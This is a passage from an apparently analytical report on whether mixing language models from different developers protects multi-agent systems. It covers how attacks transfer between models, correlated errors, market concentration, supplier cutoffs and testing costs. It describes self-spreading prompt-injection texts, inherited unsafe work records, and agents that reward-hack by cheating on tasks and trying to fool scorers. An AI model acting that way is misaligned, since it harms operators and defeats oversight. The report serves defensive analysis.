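All three ratios are above a third. They may be too low, because the Qwen recipient also had weakened refusals, and an ordinary Qwen model would probably have done harm less often. With 20 runs per cell, the two GLM models differ by only three scenarios, and Qwen and DeepSeek by two. But the difference between Qwen and GLM-5.3 Flash, 19 scenarios against 8, is too large to be chance.

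The models rank in the same order for direct requests as for inherited records. This suggests that the results mostly reflect how compliant each recipient is, and that Qwen is not more susceptible to a record because it came from Qwen. If so, the calculation for a fixed text applies, in which only the recipient's model matters. Suppose a uniform population of this Qwen version had an R of 3. An even mixture of the four models would have an R of about 2.2, and a uniform population of GLM-5.3 Flash about 1.3, so choosing the most resistant model would lower R more than mixing would.

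Wu and colleagues' records all came from one author model, so their results cannot show whether models are especially likely to continue work in their own style. A fuller experiment would test this by having each of the four models write records for all four, including itself, which makes 16 combinations.

The study also suggests that the pattern isn't confined to these four. A second DeepSeek service did harm in all 20 scenarios, and a third-party service offering a model labelled GPT-5.5 did harm in 10 of the 19 that its filters allowed through. These two services received the records partly rewritten as text, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

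The researchers also cut records short to find out which part influences the recipient. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of 22 cases where the shortened record still contained a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 cases where it ended mid-text. They didn't assign the cuts at random, so something else about those scenarios could explain the difference. But it makes sense that a ready-made action would transfer easily between models, since any model that uses the same tools can execute it, whatever its weights.

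### Tests of mixed populations

Measurements on pairs of models don't show how a whole mixed group behaves, and experiments on whole groups have mostly studied bias and opinion. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, compared a system that mixed two models with two systems that each used only one of them. They adapted 70 scenarios from an Anthropic discrimination benchmark, such as deciding who should be first to receive an organ transplant, and gave each scenario three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent divided its preference among the candidates and passed its reasons to the next agents. They measured the inequality of these preferences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all candidates get equal shares and 1 when one candidate gets everything.

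Li and colleagues then connected agents in a dense network and divided the final coefficient by that of the first agent. A uniform system of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, became 2.04 times as lopsided, compared with 1.20 times for a uniform system of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and 1.44 times for the mixture. The mixture did somewhat better than the two uniform systems' average of 1.62 but worse than DeepSeek-R1 alone, as one would expect from averaging the models' susceptibilities. They concluded that mixing models does not by itself prevent the amplification of bias.

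The test offers limited evidence about attacks because nobody planted the bias, which grew out of small initial leanings, and because the scores depend on how biased the first agent was. An agent that amplifies its neighbour's slight preference may behave differently when an attacker gives it an instruction.

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced some agents' answers with biased ones and compared the resulting decisions with those from an unaltered run. The agents made three yes-or-no predictions, about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a patient would return to hospital. The researchers used models from the Qwen family and Google's Gemma family in five network layouts.

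Some models barely reacted to the planted answers, and some adopted them. Others changed many of their decisions without favouring the planted bias, and a few moved away from it. In a mixed population, an agent that moves away from the bias could slow an outbreak more than one that ignores it. An agent whose decisions change without favouring the bias could still do its own work badly, and a count of infected agents would not include that damage. Chataigner and colleagues also found that the group's final decisions often hid changes among individual agents.

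Li and colleagues' result is consistent with an earlier comparison in *Contagion Networks*, where mixing three models barely reduced the spread of preferences about how to judge answers. Neither comparison involved an infectious attack. A direct test would release the same self-spreading text into a mixed population and into uniform populations of each of its models, with the same number of agents, connections and tasks. It would need many repetitions, because a small outbreak may take off or die out by chance. It should also include an attack designed for the mixed population.

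### Which attacks have a low c, and whether an attacker can raise it

The table gathers the evidence for models of separate origin. The entries in the last column are rough judgements except where a number appears.

| Kind of attack | Main evidence | Likely c |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures tuned to one model | Schaeffer's tests of more than 40 models | Close to 0 |
| Strings from a computer search | Zou's tests on commercial models | Anywhere from near 0 to high, depending on the recipient |
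| Traits hidden in training data | Cloud's lists of numbers | Close to 0 |
| Hidden numbers in messages | Weckbecker and colleagues, as a prediction | Close to 0 for the behaviour, perhaps higher for the message |
| Many small cues in the wording | Boix-Adsera and Tessler | Above 0 |
| Self-spreading ideas and instructions | *Mind Viruses* | About 0 for action texts into Claude Sonnet 4.6, high from Claude Haiku 4.5 into Gemini 3 Flash |
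| Unsafe work in progress | Wu and colleagues | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The attacks with the lowest c are also the least suited to spreading through conversation, because rewording spoils most of them. Plain-language attacks spread best between agents and also have the highest c. Mixing models therefore protects best against the attacks that least threaten a population of conversing agents. Image attacks are the main exception, because agents can pass images on unchanged, so mixing models might help a good deal in a population that shares images.

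An attacker who expects a mixture can raise c in several ways. One is to tune a single attack against several models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this improved transfer to a chosen model only when the models used for tuning closely resembled it, so it may not do much against a well-chosen mixture. For plain-text attacks, it may be enough to develop the attack on the most resistant model available, as the transfer from Haiku to Gemini 3 Flash suggests. Adding a weaker model to the population is then unlikely to help, because text that defeats the stronger model will probably defeat the weaker one too.

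An attacker could also combine separate attacks for each model in one message, just as worm writers put several exploits in one worm. If every part worked, c would rise towards 1. But each agent would have to pass on the whole message, including the parts that had no effect on it. In the virus chain, agents often dropped or reworded what they received unless the text persuaded them to copy it exactly. A longer message would also give a filter more to detect.

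These methods still need at least one working attack on each model, and sometimes there isn't one. In *Mind Viruses*, the search for action texts failed against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and against Haiku agents that had been warned, although the idea of AI welfare did spread among Sonnet agents in the coding setting. When a model resists attacks this well, mixing in other models mainly protects against a future attack that gets past it. Mixing protects less if that attack also works on the other models, and the evidence on plain-language attacks suggests that it often would.

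## How different are the models on the market?

Operators can choose among hundreds of models from dozens of companies, but many of these models make the same mistakes. When two models both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer much more often than they would by guessing at random, and the most accurate models tend to agree the most. Some products with different names also share a base model. Buying from several companies helps if one of them cuts off access, but that is separate from resisting attacks.

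### A test with ordinary programs

Engineers ran into this problem before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output is used. The calculations that made this method look reliable assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

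Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simulated missile-defence system. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial inputs. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

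Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching doesn't explain this, because programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them too.

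Some parts of the task seem to have been hard for everyone. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but it isn't when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

The same data also show that separate versions were useful. When one program failed on an input, another picked at random failed on it about 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, but the second program was still right in about 98% of cases. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and warned that their result came from one small application. Advocates of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some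 of them had misdescribed it.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

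On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13%. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which factors make two models agree more often. On HELM, which includes many commercial models, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. Shared origins had a larger effect on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most models are open. A shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, compared with 5 for accuracy.

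Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a statistic they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that barely prefers an answer doesn't count as identical to one that is sure of it.

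Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both benchmarks, κ rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid the trend. They caution that all the questions were multiple choice.

Shared mistakes are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judge models in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy.

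*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "monoculture collapse" to describe agents on similar models failing on the same inputs. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains that a supervisor may miss this shared failure because several agents confidently reaching the same conclusion looks exactly like successful checking.

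### Is the agreement real?

Random choice is a weak baseline because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting, so even independent models would often fail together. To account for this, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. (Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' paper.) Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

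Jo and colleagues' second experiment points the other way. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no correlation, because the method attributes a mistake shared by the whole family to the difficulty of the question. The correlation came back as they added other companies' models. If every model on the market had the same blind spot, this method would miss it. They could not tell which explanation is right for HELM.

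A joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause, but the remedy differs. If two models fail together because they have a common origin, replacing one with a less closely related model might help, but changing suppliers won't help with an input that is hard for any model.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found evidence that models that write less alike also fail together less often. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran the answers through a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If two models' answers compress better together than apart, the models probably write in similar ways. After discounting similarities that come only from how often each character appears, Tieman and Markou compared each pair's similarity with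 how often the two models failed together on ten unrelated benchmarks.

The least alike pairs of models shared failures less than the most alike pairs, scoring 0.086 against 0.167 on a scale where 0 is chance, which is 48% lower. Similarity in the meaning of their answers did not predict shared failure, which was about 0.14 at both ends of that scale. Tieman and Markou's baseline allows for tempting wrong answers but not for how hard each question is, so Jo and colleagues' objection still partly applies. Tieman and Markou have also not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group of agents safer.

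Comparing models in pairs can understate the risk that a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and the benchmark's key might have wrong answers for a few of those problems. But a weakness shared by every model would also produce this pattern, and would let one attack take over an entire mixed population.

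Voting does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

### Company names as a guide

Chen, *Hidden Clones* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) each compared models from the same company with models from different companies. *Hidden Clones* covers 17 models that answer questions about images. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, models judged which of two answers was better. The table shows how strongly the models' errors were correlated, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

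| Test | Same company or family | Different companies or families |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmarks (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Questions about images (*Hidden Clones*) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Judging answers, leading commercial models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 |

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation a little in three of the tests and not at all in the fourth. In *Hidden Clones*, the 17 models together were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Differences in capability reduced the correlation much more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between a leading commercial model and an open-weight one, whose weights anyone can download, was only 0.07. An operator who wants two strong models may therefore have to accept a weaker one to get independence.

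The results also vary with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks was only 0.12, while eight other models had correlations of 0.85 to 0.95 with each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models' errors on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus are correlated too. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because sensible forecasters all miss the same surprises. An operator would have to measure the correlation on its own tasks.

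None of these tests involved an attack. Models from the same company or with similar exam results may still differ in how well they resist attacks, as the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests.

### Why models from different companies resemble each other

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, including websites, books and computer code. A common misconception in that text can end up in all of the models, much as separate programmers made the same mistake about cosines.

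Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a second cause. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Each combines weights from one company with a way of reasoning from another. Distillation probably doesn't copy every quirk, since hidden traits seem to pass reliably only between models that share a base. But companies seldom disclose whose outputs they trained on, so a buyer can rarely rule out distillation.

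Companies also build products by fine-tuning open models. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, released its own model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that this came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president then said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same version of Kimi and that 85% of its computing went to Cursor's own training.

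That much extra training may well have changed which attacks work on Composer, but it isn't safe to assume so. A customer who wanted two different models could have chosen Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 without learning from Cursor that they were related.

Kim and colleagues may have found another such pair. On HELM, a Google model called text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business-software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match that closely, but Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the two. A buyer can compare the errors of any two products this way with little effort.

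Agents on unrelated models may also use the same software. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard format through which agents find and call outside tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. An agent that uses the protocol reads a description of each tool, written by the tool's author. A malicious description can therefore reach agents on any model, though whether an agent obeys it still depends on the model. Other flaws can affect agents regardless of their model. In July 2025 the security firm JFrog reported a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely downloaded program that connects agents to tools over the protocol. A malicious tool server could exploit the flaw to run commands on the user's computer.

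### How concentrated the market is

In November 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, published a survey of financial firms' use of AI. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named. The figure for cloud computing was 73%. The survey is now two years old and dates from before most firms had agents. At the end of 2025, Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 40%, 27% and 21% of business spending on access to language models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its ranking of the three deserves some caution, but the market would be concentrated even if their combined share were well below 88%.

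Financial regulators have since warned about correlated models as well as dominant suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, said that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. It compared this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, discussed how authorities could monitor firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. Counting suppliers is easier than checking whether their models make the same mistakes, but a bank that moved half its work to another supplier's model would look safer by that measure even if both models misjudged the same loans.

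Intermediaries add another kind of concentration. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one account, and Chen used it for all 67 of his. This is convenient for research, but a firm that relied on one intermediary could lose access to all its models at once if that intermediary had a fault.

### Losing access to a model

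A second supplier is useful even if its model has the same weaknesses as the first supplier's, because a supplier can stop selling. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor in a share deal worth $60 billion. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI said that, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies, it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

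OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most that the contract provided. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, but Cursor loses its contractual right to future models, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). IDC also sees a commercial motive, since OpenAI sells a competing coding tool. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, another coding tool, under a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude models. The press was reporting at the time that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

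Cursor could fall back on Composer, which is built on Kimi. OpenAI could end its contract with Cursor, but Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi's weights because it had already published them. Building on Kimi therefore made Cursor less dependent on OpenAI, though it also makes Composer a doubtful defence against an attack on Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is also training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware.

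The table compares the two kinds of protection for some possible pairs.

| Pair | If an attack works on one model | If a supplier cuts off access |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 | Probably little protection, because they share a base model | Good protection if different companies run them |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Some protection, depending on the attack | None if the dispute is with Anthropic |
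| The same open model at two hosting companies | None | Good protection |
| Two unrelated models through one intermediary | Depends on whether the attack transfers | Good against one developer, none against the intermediary |

Having a second contract is not enough if nobody has prepared the agents to use the other model, and that preparation takes work.

### Many models or a few

Governments also influence how many models there are, and people who worry about AI disagree about how many there should be. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argues for many. In *Plural AI*, his reprint of an interview with the publication Superalignment, Naam (2026) compares AI to the printing press and the internet and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he fears concentrated power more than widespread access to AI.

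Part of Naam's case is about security. He expects attacks on software to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do, but he thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run if they have good AI everywhere. He says restricting open models would not stop many current attacks, because attackers often trick closed commercial models into helping them. He would also like companies to use each other's models to check their own. He thinks having several competing closed developers is much safer than having a single laboratory, and that open models are a further improvement.

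The case for a few closely controlled models starts from the possibility that one could do irreparable harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future technology might let a small group devastate civilisation, and that the world could then need far stronger surveillance and global governance to survive. If advanced AI is such a technology, each additional developer adds to the risk that a model is stolen or that someone neglects safety to keep up with rivals. A few developers are also easier to inspect. Somebody can accept this argument and still prefer several developers under strict supervision, although Naam's interviewers present this side as wanting a single all-powerful coordinator.

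The disagreement is partly about which kind of failure would be worst. Adding independent models makes it more likely that at least one will fail badly but much less likely that all of them will. Having more models is therefore safer if society can cope with one failure while the others keep working, but more dangerous if a single failure would be fatal. Naam seems to accept this, since he says he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk".

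Correlated errors weaken his idea of companies checking each other's models, because the checkers would miss some of the same problems. They also give little support to the other side, because the mistakes of the few leading models overlap most. But the number of developers does not determine how different the models are. A regulator could license three companies and require them to train on substantially different data, while an open market with hundreds of products could consist mostly of fine-tuned versions of Kimi and Qwen.

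## What does running several models cost?

Even when an operator finds models that really differ, the second and third choices may do the work worse than the first or be easier to attack, and each model adds the expense of its own tests, prompts, contract and repairs. But a well-chosen combination can sometimes do better work than any single model, which may offset some of the extra risk.

### The weakest agent with useful access

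An attacker who can write to several agents will try the one that is easiest to manipulate. The usual method is prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent reads, like the poisoned e-mails in Lee and Tiwari's tests. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, tests models against prompt injection using attacks that contestants submitted to its public competitions. It reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

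The table shows how the results changed during 2026. The July figures come from one of Anthropic's system cards (documents describing how a provider tested a model), as quoted in the Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The September figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The December figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which summarises the company's new public tracker.

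| 2026 | Most resistant model | Best model from another company | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% | Meta's Muse Spark, 16.5% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 43.9% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, 1.0% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% | Most other companies' models, 24 to 53% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Anthropic's models, "close behind" | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |

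In July and September, an operator who had the most resistant model and wanted to add one from another company had to accept a model that was eight or nine times easier to break. By December that gap had almost disappeared for anyone who could use the newest models from both Google and Anthropic, but it was still very large for some open models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a problem for deliberate diversity, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found almost no correlation between the errors of a leading commercial model and those of an open one.

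The three sets of results are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had changed the test. According to Anthropic's card, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, so the benchmark measures resistance to attacks that transfer well. Models that took part in the competitions usually do worse on it because contestants tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic left them out. This gap is some evidence for diversity, since tailored attacks seem to work less well on other models. It also suggests that a new model may score well partly because few people have tried to break it yet.

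Other tests rank the same models differently. In July's results, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted best among OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models and Luna worst. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, where attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol and 2.94% on Luna. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models for Cisco and found that rankings also differed between single-message attacks and attacks over a longer conversation. Absolute rates vary even more. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, put eight leading models through 147 office scenarios, and every model failed most of them. The test comes from Alice, a security company that sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to make it hard, but an operator still can't assume that a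 2% score will hold in its own offices.

A provider's most capable model may not be its most resistant to attack. Anthropic's card describes an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios and then ran unchanged against newer ones, making 200 attempts at each scenario. It broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, Opus 5 in 27 and the smaller Sonnet 5 in 7. The attacker had never trained against Fable 5.1, so an operator who runs an old and a new version from the same family may get very little diversity.

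How much a weak agent matters depends on what it can do. If it can read customer records or send payments, the attacker doesn't need to go further. If it can only sort incoming mail, the attacker still has to reach an agent with more access, and a resistant model may refuse to go along. But if agents carry out each other's requests without checking them, the attacker can move from one to the next, as with computers that trust one another.

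### Uneven work

A weaker model also makes more mistakes, and other agents build on them. Suppose every job passes through five agents in turn, each does its step properly 98% of the time, and nobody corrects errors. They get the whole job right about 90% of the time. If one of the five moves to a model that does its step properly only 90% of the time, that falls to about 83%.

Some agents cheat on a task while appearing to complete it, which is called reward hacking. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were attempting this when they looked for ways to fool the scorer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary tasks. According to iAfrica, OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the lowest at 0.8%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

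An operator who chose a second model only for its resistance to injection could therefore end up with one that often cheats. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best non-Claude model in September's injection results, and the next model in the same line had the 62.8% cheating rate. In a mixed population, that model's invented results would go to agents with no particular reason to doubt them.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2026) says it runs private evaluations for AI laboratories but funds its public ones itself and controls what they report. It built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model ranked last for prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have won Nvidia a good score there.

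### Testing every model and every direction

If all agents run the same model, the operator has only one combination of message sender and recipient to test. With four models, there are 16. Both directions between two models need testing because an attack can pass from one to the other but fail in reverse, as some texts in *Mind Viruses* did.

To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs of each combination without a success. That means about 300 runs for the uniform population and 4,800 for the four models, and the tester has to repeat them for each kind of attack and each kind of work.

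Testing each model separately takes fewer measurements than testing every pair. Wang and Zhang followed a harmless marker through agents on five leading models and recorded whether each agent saw it, stored it, passed it on and acted on it. Every agent saw the marker, but the models differed in what happened afterwards. An operator could measure how often each model passes an attack on and how often each adopts one, then multiply the two rates for any pair, so four models would need eight measurements instead of 16. But multiplying assumes that a recipient treats a message the same way whoever wrote it. If the operator is counting on infected agents to write messages that work best on their own model, this assumption needs testing, and only tests of pairs can do that.

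Operators have to repeat this testing when they adopt new model versions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* reports that a new frontier model arrives roughly every six to eight weeks. When one of four models changes, seven of the 16 combinations need testing again. If all four providers released a new version every eight weeks and the operator adopted each one, the operator would run about 180 re-tests a year, compared with six or seven for a uniform population.

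An operator can skip some of these by pinning, which means staying on a fixed version until somebody decides to change it. Pierguido Iezzi, a cybersecurity director interviewed by Help Net Security, recommends pinning, keeping a dated log of every approved change, and taking new baseline measurements after each update. If the agents' behaviour shifts when the log shows no change, somebody should investigate. Iezzi says he and his colleagues have not tested this method against a live attacker. An operator running four models has four logs to compare, and a change in one model can alter the behaviour of agents on another by changing the messages they receive.

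Pinning works only while the provider keeps the old version running. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. An operator with four commercial providers has four retirement schedules to follow, and a retirement may force it to adopt a new version before it has finished testing the last one. Open models avoid this problem because an operator with the weights can run them for as long as it likes.

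### What an auditor can see

Auditors of a mixed population have to work with different evidence for each model. METR's investigators could follow the attack on Hugging Face partly because they read the agents' reasoning on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that users normally see final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, and that the company protects the full reasoning because rivals could use it to train their own models. An operator that runs an open model itself can read everything the model writes. If an agent using an open model and an agent using an OpenAI model both pass on a harmful message, the auditor may be able to explain why the first did so but see only that the second did.

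Safety documents are also hard to compare. VentureBeat looked at what three providers disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in each setting, from 0% to 78.6%, and showed how they rose over as many as 200 attempts. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google reported only Gemini 3's improvements over earlier models. In a later comparison, VentureBeat noted that Meta tests its guard software separately from its open models. Two guards together cut successful attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%, but an operator can learn little from that result about a Meta model that runs without them.

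Even models from the same company can refuse at different rates. In Anthropic's tests without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious coding requests and Sonnet 5 refused 90.7%. When the models controlled a computer's screen or command line, Opus 5 refused more often than Sonnet 5 (93.75% against 84.68%). An auditor who sees one agent refuse a request and another accept it can't tell from this alone that an attack has taken over the second agent, because the two may run on models with different refusal rates.

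The model a firm contracts for may not be the one that answers. When one of Anthropic's filters stops a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This happened in 23% of Gray Swan's test runs and about half of the coding runs. Opus 4.8 resisted injection about as well, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs, compared with four in 5,471 for Fable 5.1. But a firm that ran the two models side by side for diversity would have had Opus 4.8 answering for both in much of its coding work. To know how mixed its population is, an operator needs a record of which model wrote each reply.

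Provider filters can also interfere with the tests. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking filters on, so their tests measure the model and the filters together. Wu and colleagues lost some of their runs to filters. An operator that sends test attacks through four providers should expect to lose some too, and the missing runs won't be the same for every model.

### Prompts, contracts and switching

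Most of the everyday expense comes from fitting each model into the firm's systems. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri warned that two models may interpret the same prompt differently, even when they come from the same provider. He gave the example of a pricing agent that cuts a price after a firm switches models, so the firm sells 10,000 units at a price it didn't expect. Firms that mix models run this risk all the time, because they have agents on different models working under the same instructions.

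Gualtieri advises giving each agent a narrow job and a very precise prompt, so that different models are more likely to behave alike. This makes the work more consistent, but it probably does less to make the models behave alike under attack, because a prompt that specifies the job exactly may still not cover what an attacker sends.

Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer of the sales-software company 6sense, listed what is hardest to move from one model to another. Fine-tuned models are hard to move because the extra training applies to one set of weights. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that let a program search documents by meaning, work only with the model that produced them, so the firm has to process its documents again. Prompts adjusted to one model's quirks don't transfer well either, and neither does the history of past evaluations, because it describes how the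 old model behaved. 6sense keeps all of these to a minimum and tests each new agent in seven areas. Bloomston said the stored tests turn a model change "from a leap of faith into a regression test", meaning a check that whatever used to work still does.

6sense would need most of this preparation to switch safely from one supplier to another, so a careful firm would pay part of the cost of a mixed population anyway. Running two models all the time also keeps the second one ready. A firm that has tests for both but uses only one still has to keep the spare up to date as its prompts and tools change.

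Each new provider can mean another contract, because European data-protection law requires a firm to have a written agreement with every company that processes personal data on its behalf. It is also one more company that could leak the data. Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer of the drug company Sanofi, told IT Brew that he had avoided early AI contracts partly because he didn't want to lock the firm into deals that would take in its data. Sanofi built its own internal system with outside help and is still working out how to separate itself from suppliers as they add their own agents.

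Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at Gartner, said that AI companies usually subsidise the use of their products, which makes it cheap to start with any of them. The cost comes later, when the IT department has to maintain what everyone has started. He advises firms to avoid long contracts and to negotiate before signing how they will get their data, models and agents out. A firm that splits its spending among several providers also loses some bargaining power with each of them.

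### Repairs from several providers

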